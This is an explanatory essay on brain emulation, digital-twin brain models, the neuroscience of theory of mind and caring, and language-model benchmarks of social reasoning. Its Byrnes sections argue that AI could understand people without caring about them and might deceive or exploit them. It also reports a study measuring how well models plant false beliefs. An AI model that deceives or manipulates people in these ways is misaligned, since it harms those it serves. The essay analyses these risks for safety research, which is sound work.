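Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a model trained on fMRI recordings from more than 700 volunteers, who saw or heard images, videos, podcasts and text. The previous version used recordings from four people. Meta says the new model can predict brain responses in people it has no data on, and for languages and tasks it was not trained on. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, the model's developers caution that such predictions still need testing in real experiments.

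To build these models, researchers start from an existing AI system and learn to translate its internal activity into brain activity. This works partly because AI systems trained on speech, text or images already develop internal patterns that resemble those in the brain. So far, this approach has done more for neuroscience than for AI.

### Measured gains in AI systems

Moussa and Toneva found that their brain-trained networks also did better on tasks that depend on the meaning of speech. But each network had only 90 million adjustable values, which is tiny by current standards. A leading AI system has already learned a great deal about meaning from text, so brain scans might add nothing to it.

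The largest reported gains are in image recognition. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* collects results from four studies that used recordings from animals to make networks harder to confuse:

| Brain recordings | Test images | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 mouse neurons | Random noise added | 12.9% to 22.5% |
| 188 monkey neurons | Altered to fool the network | 9.6% to 20.9% |
| 102 monkey neurons | Altered to fool the network | 18.1% to 37.1% |
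| 458 monkey neurons | Distorted | 9.0% |

Most of the studies compared their networks with ordinary ones that had no protection against adversarial images, so these gains may be less impressive than they look for so few neurons. Engineers already have a better defence, called adversarial training, in which the network practises on such images.

Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation to compare imitating the brain with adversarial training. An artificial network that was already hard to fool stood in for the brain, and they trained other networks to imitate its internal activity. With the least training data, a network trained with neither method classified 45% of the altered examples correctly. Imitation raised this to 62%, and adversarial training raised it to 68%. Combining them added at most one more percentage point, but that is still useful because getting the same improvement from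 adversarial training alone can take about twice as much computing.

Real brain data would probably help less, because it is noisy. In a second simulation, the benefit of imitation shrank and eventually disappeared as the researchers added noise to the recorded activity. A good digital twin might solve this by predicting a neuron's typical response without the random variation.

They therefore recommend recording how real neurons respond to adversarial images, and comparing brain-trained networks with the best existing defences. Much of the prominent work since 2024 has instead focused on larger models that predict brain activity more accurately. Those models may eventually supply the clean data that the proposal needs, but predicting brain scans more accurately does not by itself make an AI system safer.

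### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

Stanford University announced the newest and most ambitious of these efforts on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train a model on about 14,000 hours of recordings, collected from roughly 100 people over five years. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for it, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

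The average volunteer would spend about 140 hours in the scanners, nearly nine times as long as each person whose data Moussa and Toneva used for training. The project will combine two kinds of recording. A powerful fMRI scanner shows where activity occurs to within about a millimetre, but is slow. A wearable helmet measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce with millisecond timing, but locates their source poorly.

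Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten rounds of experiments, each adding a different area of mental life. In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced. The team will run this round once with each type of scanner. It will then test the model on conditions left out of training and on other laboratories' data, and compare it with simpler models.

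The project's boldest idea is that a model forced to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will show brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can. The team hopes for detail comparable to recordings from inside the skull. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) gives this some support. Language models trained on fMRI data became better at predicting signals from electrodes placed directly on the brain, which suggests that they had learned something about the brain and not just about blood flow.

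Resolving single neurons would be much harder, because each reading combines the activity of thousands of them. The model might produce plausible detail that is wrong, so the team would need electrode recordings to check its output.

The researchers also want to predict what happens when someone disturbs the brain's activity. Stanford professor Daniel Yamins gives the example of finding where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*). Recordings of undisturbed brains may not be enough, because they don't show which areas affect which. In November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit volunteers, so it has no results yet.

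Stanford's stated aims are in neuroscience and medicine, but it plans to make the data and models freely available to researchers, who could use them to train other AI systems. Neither scanner can show a synapse changing, so the data would contain little direct evidence of how the brain learns. The release would therefore reveal much less than the 2026 essay warns emulation research could.

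## How brains understand other people, and what a copy would have to keep

The 2026 essay against emulation research warns that a partly copied brain could have human abilities without human kindness. If people used the same circuits to predict others and to care about them, engineers who copied the circuits for one would get the other too. The evidence suggests that the two sets of circuits are at least partly separate, though neuroscientists know more about how people predict others than about why they care.

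### The false-belief task

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a puppet show. A puppet puts a toy in a basket and leaves. While it is away, someone moves the toy to a box. When the puppet returns, a child has to predict where it will look for the toy. As Saxe (2009) explains in *Theory of mind neural basis*, three-year-olds choose the box, where the toy is, while older children choose the basket, where the puppet last saw it.

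The test works only if the puppet's belief is false. If the puppet had watched the move, a child could give the right answer just by saying where the toy is, without considering what the puppet thinks.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the child also has to follow the story and resist naming the toy's real location. Saxe, Carey and Kanwisher (2004), in *Understanding other minds*, therefore discuss language and self-control separately from the understanding of beliefs. Some researchers have tried to avoid these problems by tracking younger children's eyes. A well-known 2007 experiment appeared to show two-year-olds looking towards the place where someone with a false belief would search. But *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) concludes that the method doesn't reliably make children anticipate what the person will do, so it can't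 show whether they understand false beliefs.

It is therefore still unclear how much of theory of mind is inborn. This matters for emulation because much of what a person has learned probably depends on the strengths of particular synapses. A model that used average values for each type of cell might lose that learning.

### Inference, simulation and interaction

One account is that people pass the test by inference. They apply general rules about minds to the puppet, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. Psychologists call this the "theory-theory", because it compares everyday knowledge of minds to a scientific theory. The main rival account is simulation, in which people imagine having seen only what the puppet saw, notice that they would look in the basket, and conclude that the puppet will too.

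Philosophers such as Shaun Gallagher think both accounts focus too much on spectators, such as a child watching a puppet. In a conversation, people respond to each other's tone, gaze and gestures, and each response changes what the other person does next. On this view, much of their understanding of each other comes from the interaction itself.

A copy would need different things under each account. Inference needs only knowledge, so any machine that had learned enough about people could do it. Simulation works well only if the machine's own reactions resemble a person's, which would give an emulation an advantage over other AI. If understanding comes from interaction, the copy needs a voice, preferably a face, and the ability to respond at about human speed. The Fudan brain model ran at least 65 times slower than real time, so at that speed a response that takes a person one second would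 take an emulation more than a minute.

### Brain regions that respond to beliefs

Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, used fMRI to look for brain areas that respond to other people's thoughts. They had 25 adults read very short stories. In one, a boy spends hours tearing newspaper into strips for an art project and goes out to buy flour. His mother comes home and throws the strips away. To make sense of this, the reader has to realise that she thought they were rubbish. In other stories the hidden cause was physical. For example, someone leaves a pot of water on a low heat overnight, and by morning the water is gone.

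In 22 of the 25 people, the stories about thoughts produced a stronger response in the temporo-parietal junction, an area above and behind the ear.

This area might simply respond to anything that misrepresents the world, so Saxe and Kanwisher ran a second experiment with false photographs. In one story, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple down while the film is developing. The photograph, like a false belief, no longer matches the world, but the story involves nobody's thoughts. In seven people who took part in both experiments, false beliefs raised the signal by 1.6% and false photographs by 0.7%. Readers took slightly longer to answer questions about the photographs, so difficulty doesn't explain the larger response to beliefs.

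The area also responded to stories about what people wanted. It responded no more to descriptions of someone's height or clothes than to descriptions of objects, so it wasn't just detecting that a story had a person in it. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, responded more to false beliefs than to false photographs too. *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing*, a meta-analysis, found consistent activity in both areas when people think about others' beliefs. More than 20 experiments contributed to each result.

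Mitchell, in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, objected that this area also responds when people shift their attention. Later scans found that the peaks in activity for thinking about beliefs and for shifting attention were 6 to 10 millimetres apart, which suggests that neighbouring regions do different jobs. Either way, scans show roughly where the brain processes other people's beliefs but not how, and an emulation would have to reproduce the mechanism.

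### Neurons that track another person's belief

In *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) recorded 212 single neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of 11 people. The volunteers were having brain surgery for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, according to Massachusetts General Hospital (2021). They listened to short stories and answered questions about them. In one story, you and Tom see a jar on a table, then Tom leaves and you move the jar to a cupboard. The volunteers had to say where Tom thinks the jar is. In another version, you leave the jar on the table, so Tom's belief stays true.

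Forty-nine of the neurons fired differently depending on whether the other person's belief was true or false. A program used their combined activity to predict which kind of belief the volunteer was considering, and was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The neurons might just have been registering that the jar had moved. To check this, Jamali and colleagues also asked about physical records, such as a photograph that no longer matched reality. The program did no better than chance on these. In another variation, Tom watches through the window while you move the jar, so he knows where it is. The program was still right 77% of the time, which suggests that the neurons tracked what Tom believed rather than what had happened to the jar.

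The activity also contained some information about what the other person believed. The program tried to make four two-way distinctions at once:

1. Was the question about a belief?
2. Was the belief false?
3. Did it concern what something was or where it was?
4. Did it involve a particular kind of thing, such as a food or a container?

The program got all four right 36% of the time, compared with (1/2)^4 = 6.25% for guessing. Its accuracy at telling true beliefs from false ones fell from 72% to 56% when volunteers gave a wrong answer, so the activity was related to how well people did the task.

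These results are a problem for the simplest version of simulation, in which the brain represents Tom's belief with the same neurons it uses for a person's own beliefs. Jamali and colleagues tested this by recording another 112 neurons while volunteers judged their own imagined beliefs. Some of these neurons distinguished true beliefs from false ones, but the neurons that tracked other people's beliefs did not indicate whether the volunteers' own beliefs were true or false. The test is slightly artificial because nobody can hold a belief while knowing it is false.

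Other evidence is mixed. In *Neural activity in macaque medial frontal cortex represents others' choices* (Falcone, Cirillo and colleagues, 2017), two monkeys took turns with a human and had to avoid the human's last choice. Some neurons were involved only in predicting the human's choice, while others were involved in both players' choices but with a different pattern of activity for each. *Constructing Others' Beliefs from One's Own Using Medial Frontal Cortex* (Kolling, Braunsdorf and colleagues, 2021) links the same part of the brain to using private knowledge in one's own decisions. People have to set that knowledge aside to predict what someone without it will do. A brain could start from its own view and then correct it, which would combine simulation with inference.

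Jamali and colleagues only recorded the neurons, so they can't show that people need these particular cells to understand beliefs. The team later found that its electrodes had been farther back than first reported, near or outside the areas that respond in brain scans. Still, the results suggest that belief tracking uses spiking neurons in the cortex, as much other thinking does. A model accurate enough for the rest of the cortex might therefore reproduce this ability without special additions.

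### The dispute over mirror neurons

The best-known evidence for simulation came from mirror neurons, which researchers discovered in macaques in 1992. These neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees someone else perform one. This led to the theory that when we watch someone act, our brains covertly imitate the action, which tells us what the person intends. A post on Cognition and Culture describes and criticises this theory.

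Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022) tested the theory in *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions* by disrupting a mirror area in the left frontal lobe with magnetic pulses. Thirty-six people looked at pictures of hands and judged whether a phrase matched. Some phrases described the action ("to turn") and others its purpose ("to open"). Pulses to the mirror area made people about a tenth of a second slower than pulses to the top of the head. They also interfered with judging purposes, but the amount depended on how much they had interfered with recognising actions.

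In a second experiment, Thompson and colleagues scanned people doing the same task. Mirror areas responded when people identified actions. When they identified intentions, the additional activity was in areas associated with thinking about minds.

Catmur also co-wrote *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, a review that similarly concludes that mirror areas help with simple distinctions, such as types of grip, but not with working out intentions. *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions* reports that most mirror neurons in one part of the macaque brain represent an action differently when the monkey sees it than when the monkey performs it.

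However, recognising an action can be a necessary first step towards understanding it. In *Learning to understand others' actions*, Press, Heyes and Kilner argue that mirror neurons could acquire their properties through learning and still help people infer what others are doing. A copy without mirror neurons might struggle to see that a hand is turning a lid, and would then be less likely to work out why.

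### Where caring comes from

Predicting what someone will do doesn't give you a reason to help them. Much of the motivation to help appears to depend on structures deep in the brain, especially the hypothalamus, a region about the size of an almond that also controls hunger, body temperature and the release of many hormones.

In 2011 Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology showed that the hypothalamus can directly affect social behaviour. They used light, as Shiu and colleagues did in flies, to switch on neurons in a small part of the hypothalamus in male mice. The mice attacked females, which males rarely do, and even an inflated glove. When the researchers silenced the same area, males became less likely to attack intruders. Many neurons that were active during fights went quiet during mating, and light was also less likely to provoke an attack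 then.

A small group of neurons can therefore start an attack, but how easily depends on the animal's state. Hormones such as testosterone change that state over days or weeks, and neuromodulators can change it much faster.

Oxytocin, which the hypothalamus produces, affects attachment. Researchers often study this in prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. Drugs that block oxytocin receptors can stop voles from bonding. But in 2023 researchers reported that voles bred without working receptors bonded anyway, possibly because other chemicals had taken over as the animals developed. An emulation of an adult brain would not go through that development, so if its builders left oxytocin out, it might behave more like the drugged voles than the ones bred without the receptors.

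### Courtship and aggression in the fly's wiring

Nobody has mapped a whole mammal brain, so the fruit fly is the best animal for seeing what a map can reveal about social behaviour. Males court a female by following her and vibrating a wing to make a song. Cachero, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2010), in *Sexual Dimorphism in the Fly Brain*, say that much of this behaviour appears to depend on the male form of the *fruitless* gene, which acts in about 2,000 neurons.

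In the *Cell* paper on the male fly's nervous system, Berg and colleagues report 289 types of neuron that only males have, 71 that only females have, and 138 that both sexes have in different forms. Together these are about 6% of the 8,567 types compared. Some accounts use the older figures of 262 and 114 from the 2025 preprint, where the 262 included only male-specific types.

Most of the differences between male and female flies' brains are in the higher centres, while the neurons for sensing and moving are largely the same. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* describes dense hubs that send the same sensory information to different circuits in males and females. This would explain how a male and a female can sense the same thing and respond differently. Gerry Rubin told Janelia that the comparison helps researchers find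 the neurons behind differences in behaviours such as mating and aggression. *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons* traces some of these circuits between the brain and the nerve cord, including neurons for courtship and song.

A map of a fly's wiring shows which routes a signal can take, but not when the fly will use them. A male that has recently mated may ignore a female he would otherwise chase, even though his wiring has barely changed.

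No emulation appears to have shown social behaviour yet. Eon Systems' virtual fly lives alone and only forages, grooms and eats. The company says its brain model largely lacks internal states such as readiness to mate. The wiring is a female's, so the fly couldn't court as a male does even if it had a companion.

As a first test, researchers could run Shiu's equations on the male map, switch on the sensory neurons that detect a female, and see whether the neurons that produce song fire. The same test on the female map should give a different result. Success would show that the male's wiring links detecting a female to a social response.

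### Steven Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that engineers could copy the brain's ability to learn about people well before they understand what makes people care about one another. Byrnes sets out the main idea in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026.

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. It produces nothing useful at first but improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn reactions and determines what feels rewarding. Byrnes suggests that squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status partly because their steering subsystems reward different things. Similarly, a single learning program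 can master either chess or Go, depending on which one it is rewarded for.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. The learning subsystem builds up a person's knowledge of the world, including knowledge of other people.
2. The steering subsystem supplies social drives such as compassion and guilt. Intelligence doesn't require them, because some highly capable sociopaths seem to lack several of the usual ones.
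3. Researchers will probably understand the learning subsystem first. The cortex uses similar circuits throughout, whereas the steering subsystem has hundreds of specialised ones, and most neuroscientists with an interest in AI study the learning side.
4. Developers will then build an artificial learning subsystem and choose its rewards themselves. They might, for example, reward it for increasing a company's bank balance.
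5. Such a system would learn to predict people whenever that helped it earn its reward, but it would have no inborn reason to care what happened to them.

Brain surveys give the third step some support because they have found the greatest variety of cell types in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes recommends studying those structures first and leaving a long gap before anyone works out how the cortex learns.

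The argument also shows a weakness in the usual definition of a whole-brain model. About 99% of human neurons are in the cerebellum and cortex. A model could therefore leave out the hypothalamus and brainstem and still include well over 90% of the neurons, which is enough for Zanichelli and colleagues to call it "whole brain".

### How social drives might work

Inborn circuits can't understand a sentence such as "your friend lost her job", because people have to learn language and what a job is. So how could such a circuit make you feel sorry for her? *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives Byrnes's proposed answer:

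1. Simple inborn detectors respond to faces and voices and signal that another person is present.
2. The brain learns which thoughts go with this signal, so that just thinking about your friend can trigger it.
3. The signal briefly draws attention away from your own bodily feelings. If imagining her situation produces a feeling at that moment, the inborn circuits treat it as hers.
4. If you like her, her pleasure is rewarding and her pain is unpleasant. If you hate her, the effect is reversed.

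Byrnes thinks the same mechanism could make people want to be liked. It would respond most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about you. Any pleasure they feel at those moments is often about you, so you would learn to seek it.

Byrnes is confident about the first two steps and fairly confident about the third, but calls the specific social drives speculative. If the proposal is right, simulation helps people share and care about each other's feelings, even if they use other methods to work out what others believe. This differs from the role mirror-neuron theorists gave simulation.

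### Objections to Byrnes's argument

Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who studies the cortex, divides the brain in a similar way but sees much less danger. He thinks an artificial cortex without our inborn drives would have no wish to harm anyone. But a learning system needs some goal or reward to guide it, and Byrnes argues that developers could choose one that takes no account of people. A machine trying to increase a bank balance, for example, could treat someone badly without being hostile.

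Another objection is that people may learn most of their social motives. One critic suggested to Byrnes that a few simple inborn drives might develop into many others through experience, and another wondered whether culture could teach social motives. If so, an artificial cortex that grew up among people might come to care about them. Byrnes is open to the inborn part being simple, but developers would still have to find it and build it in. A system that earned its rewards by deceiving people might not come to care about them just by living among them.

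The two subsystems may also be harder to separate than the argument implies. Evidence from newborns suggests that the brainstem directs their attention to faces and speech. Byrnes thinks AI modelled on the brain might need something similar early in training, or it could learn about clouds instead of people. A copied cortex without any steering might therefore never learn much about people. This makes the third step only slightly less worrying, because a program that pays attention to faces is much easier to write than one that feels compassion, and AI systems trained on text already pass many false-belief tests without a brainstem.

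Sociopaths show that someone can understand people well while lacking a few social drives, but not what a cortex with no human drives would be like, since they presumably have most other human drives. In a discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes says they have little sympathy or desire for approval but may still want to dominate others. He draws partly on personal acquaintance, which also weakens the example.

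In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes also discusses building social drives into AI as a possible remedy. A critic replied that nobody is nice to microorganisms, so a far more powerful AI might not be nice to us even if it had human drives. Byrnes answered that dogs can be nice to both people and goats. That weakens the objection a little, but dogs, people and goats are much more alike than people and a superintelligence would be.

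None of these objections refutes the central claim that a system can understand people without caring about them. They mainly cast doubt on how easily this would happen by accident. A complete and accurate human emulation would avoid the problem because it would include the steering subsystem, but a copy that left it out or got it wrong might not.

### What a copy would have to keep

| Ability | What the copy must keep | What a wiring map leaves out |
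|---|---|---|
| Predicting people | Learned connections in the cortex, at the right strengths | Exact strengths |
| Caring about people | Hypothalamus and brainstem, their links to the cortex, neuromodulators and hormones | Many receptors, and current chemical levels |
| Sharing feelings | The same circuits, plus signals from the body such as heartbeat and breathing | The body |
| Keeping up a relationship | Long-term plasticity | The rules by which synapses change |

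Prediction is probably the easiest of these to preserve. During a short conversation, a copy with fixed synapses could use what the original person had learned about people. Caring requires far fewer neurons but much more chemical detail, and current maps are weakest in that detail.

An inaccurate copy might not lose its kindness at once. Suppose engineers copied a woman's cortex perfectly but left out her hypothalamus, and the copy still worked. The copy would know that she loved her brother and might keep helping him out of habit. But if Byrnes is right, she would no longer get the rewards that had sustained the habit, and it could gradually fade if her brain had plasticity. A copy without plasticity would keep the habit but could never become attached to anyone new.

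A copy might also need bodily signals, but this is less certain. People paralysed from the neck down still love their families, and Byrnes notes that people can adapt to losing a gland. A rough simulation of the body might therefore be enough, but nobody has tested how rough it could be.

### One phone call

Suppose Ruth is an emulation, and her brother Daniel phones with good news. He says he has sold his flat and is signing the lease on a new one tonight. Ruth has been handling the sale, and the estate agent told her an hour ago that the buyer had pulled out, but Daniel doesn't know yet.

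A faithful copy would realise that Daniel still believed in the sale and was about to take on rent he couldn't afford. Her stomach would sink, or feel as if it did. She would tell him gently, talk through what to do, and ring the next day to see how he was.

If the copy could no longer keep Daniel's knowledge separate from her own, she would assume he had heard. She might ask how he was coping with losing the buyer and be baffled by his cheerfulness. He would find out in time, but in a clumsy way.

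Suppose instead that her social drives were missing. She would understand exactly what Daniel believed and what would happen if he signed, but his trouble wouldn't matter to her. Explaining would mean a long, awkward call, so she might just congratulate him and hang up. If she owned the new flat, she could use his mistake to get a tenant.

A copy without bodily signals might still warn him because she cared about him, but feel less of his shock when he heard the news. If her neuromodulators were stuck at one level, her mood couldn't follow the conversation. She might stay calm while he panicked, or sound frightened when they moved on to the weather.

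Without long-term plasticity, Ruth would probably have forgotten the agent's call already. She would sincerely congratulate her brother Daniel, but he couldn't tell from her words whether she had forgotten the call or didn't care.

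## Social understanding that AI has gained without copying a brain

To handle her brother's phone call, an emulated Ruth would have to keep track of what Daniel didn't know. Language models can already do this in simple cases, although nobody built them by copying a brain. They learned it from text, which is full of people who want things, misunderstand each other and act on their mistakes. Researchers mostly test how well these models predict people, which is only one of the three parts of social understanding.

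### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

The first tests gave language models written versions of the false-belief puppet show. Newer ones also check whether a model can use what it has worked out about someone. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) does this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable.

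GPT-5 and several other models got more than 95% of the first questions right. GPT-5 scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the second questions. The best score on those was 84.1%, from o1-preview, an older OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. GPT-5 also reasons before answering, so reasoning alone doesn't close the gap.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found an even larger gap in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model recognised what characters knew in 99.4% of the stories but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. It scored below the 50% expected from random guessing because it usually predicted what Mary would do if she knew about the mould.

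A reminder about the character's state of mind raised Llama's score for predicting behaviour to 63.2%, which suggests that it already had some of the missing ability but didn't use it. Showing it a solved example helped about as much, but lowered the accuracy of its judgements of that behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. Larger models may need less help, but the gap matters for anyone who relies on an AI assistant. Recognising that your friend hasn't heard the party is cancelled isn't much use if the assistant doesn't realise that she is about to drive there.

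### Acting on the inference

Other tests require a model to change what someone believes. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), models tried to persuade someone in a chat by presenting facts. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), models could not use conversation, so they had to plant beliefs by controlling what people saw.

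Each model could send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change their settings. Suppose the goal was for Liam to believe, wrongly, that a clock was in the cupboard. The model could put the clock there while he watched, send him out and then move it. Harder tasks concerned what one character believed about another's beliefs, or combined up to three goals. The 600 tasks were set in places such as a hospital and a wedding reception.

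Forty people did the same tasks by dragging items on a screen, after passing two easy ones to show that they understood. Slater and colleagues also gave the models finished stories containing the same beliefs and asked questions about them. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| | Answered every question correctly | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
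| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| People | Not tested | About 55% |

Three of the models were much better at describing beliefs than at producing them. GPT-5 was about equally good at both and was the only model to beat the human participants, though its results varied more across settings than theirs did. These models are all more than a year old, so current ones may do better. But the tasks were much easier than dealing with real people, because the characters always went where the model sent them and never asked why.

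Swindlers work by planting false beliefs. People and models were both better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider a good sign for safety. The sign is weak, because false beliefs are harder to produce when the model has to hide something, and a model could therefore get better at deception just by getting better at planning. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other capable models.

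### Beliefs about beliefs

Some tests use longer chains of beliefs, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" Answering this may take only one step of reasoning instead of two. If Amy and Ben watched together as someone put the cake in the cupboard, that event is enough to infer both what Amy believes and what she thinks Ben believes.

You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, measure how many steps a question really needs. Take a question that names k people in a chain. Let s₁ be the latest event that settles what the first person believes, s₂ the latest event that settles what the first thinks the second believes, and so on. The question's effective order is

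r = the number of different events among s₁, s₂, …, s_k

If Ben leaves and Amy then sees someone move the cake to the fridge, s₁ is the move to the fridge and s₂ is the earlier event at the cupboard. Now r = 2, and answering the question requires both steps.

Older tests rarely met this standard. Hi-ToM, for example, had 120 questions with chains of four people, but only three had an effective order of four. In 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the object's true location or the answer to a shorter question, so a model could score well without following the whole chain.

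You et al. wrote 1,000 questions that required every step of reasoning. When four recent models had to answer immediately, their average score fell from 73.5% on questions about one person's belief to 20.0% on questions about chains of four beliefs. The best model, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. With extended reasoning turned on, the four models averaged 60.5% on chains of four.

People also found the questions hard, scoring 33.3% overall and 6.7% on chains of four in a small trial. They weren't allowed to reread the stories, whereas the models had the full text, so the comparison doesn't show that models are better at this than people. The low scores do suggest that a faithful emulation would struggle with long chains, because the person it copied would.

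The models improved further when they only had to record who saw or heard each event, and an ordinary program worked out the answer from those records. With reasoning turned on, their average for chains of four rose to 83.2%. People might improve in the same way with pen and paper, but nobody has tested this.

### How a model finds the answer

You et al. also looked inside two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. They hid one paragraph of a story at a time from the part of the model producing the answer and measured how much less likely the answer became.

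Correct answers depended most on the paragraph that settled the full question. Hiding it made the answer at least about 160,000 times less likely (a drop of 12 to 17 in the natural log of its probability). When a model was wrong, it often gave the answer to a shorter question, which accounted for 75% of Gemma's errors on chains of four and half of Qwen's. In most of these errors, the paragraph that settled the shorter question had the largest effect, so the model had used evidence about the wrong person's view.

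This is stronger evidence than Jamali and colleagues got from people, because they could only record neurons. With a model, researchers can remove one piece of information and ask the same question again, as they could with an emulation.

### Training on people's choices

Researchers can train a language model on what people did, rather than rely on what it has learned from text. Centaur, which *Nature* published in 2025, began as Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and was trained further on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of the project, accepts that Centaur predicts some participants' decisions well and does remarkably well on its creators' own tests. Centaur's creators see it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how the mind works.

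*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism that produces it. Centaur would probably fit any data with regular patterns, including data that didn't come from people. This is a convincing objection to calling it a theory of the mind, since a theory should explain why people choose as they do. It matters less to someone who only wants to know what people will choose, because a simulation like Centaur can be useful for that without copying a brain.

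### Predicting particular people from interviews

Centaur learned from many people's choices. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to make AI imitate particular individuals. An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions, producing transcripts that averaged 6,491 words. They also completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and answered it again two weeks later.

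In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 information about one participant at a time and told it to answer as that person. They withheld the person's answers to the test questions.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
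| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the study is often cited for a higher number. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, reports that the interview-based agents were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. On that scale the best result in the table would be 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or 92%. But giving everyone the most common answer would already score 75%, so the scale flatters the simulations. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that simple method and the people themselves they closed:

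(72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 67%

Interviews aren't always necessary for predicting how groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that used no interviews and got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics.

The interview method failed on decisions about money. Participants played five games for real stakes, in which they could share money with, trust or cooperate with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview-based simulations were wrong by 0.28 on average, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulations' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal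 people's values but not how they act on them when something is at stake. This is a serious weakness in a model of social behaviour, because generosity is much of what the games measure.

The simulations also exaggerated. In five psychology experiments, the best-informed ones overestimated the size of the effects by a median factor of 4.9.

### A person's words and the person

The interview study is close to a real version of Zanichelli and colleagues' example of a language model trained on someone's diary, with a transcript in place of the diary. The results show how such a model can predict a person's answers well with little information about them. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The full interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four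 in ten. For instance, if a participant mentions studying full-time, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Because this is true of most students, the model can infer it without any memory of this student's life.

Suppose engineers built a simulation of Ruth from a two-hour interview, and her brother Daniel asked it what their father said on the night before her wedding. If Ruth hadn't mentioned it in the interview, the simulation might invent something so typical of their father that Daniel believed it. Researchers couldn't easily use a multiple-choice survey to distinguish the simulation from an emulation that had kept Ruth's memories, because a few facts about a person are enough to predict many of the answers. They would need questions whose answers only Ruth and a few others know.

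### Shared activity in mice and artificial agents

AI systems can also come to resemble brains without anyone training them to. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two mice at once while the animals interacted. They then looked for patterns that both brains shared. If X holds the activity of one mouse's neurons over time and Y the other's, the method finds sets of weights a and b, each of a fixed overall size, that maximise

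covariance(Xa, Yb)

The first solution is the pair of patterns, one in each brain, that rise and fall together most strongly. Further solutions are pairs with weaker correlations, and the researchers kept those more strongly correlated than chance would explain.

Shared patterns made up about 30% of the activity in inhibitory neurons but only 5% in excitatory ones. They disappeared when a divider separated the mice. Some of the shared activity reflected movements that only the partner was making, so the mice moving together doesn't fully explain the patterns.

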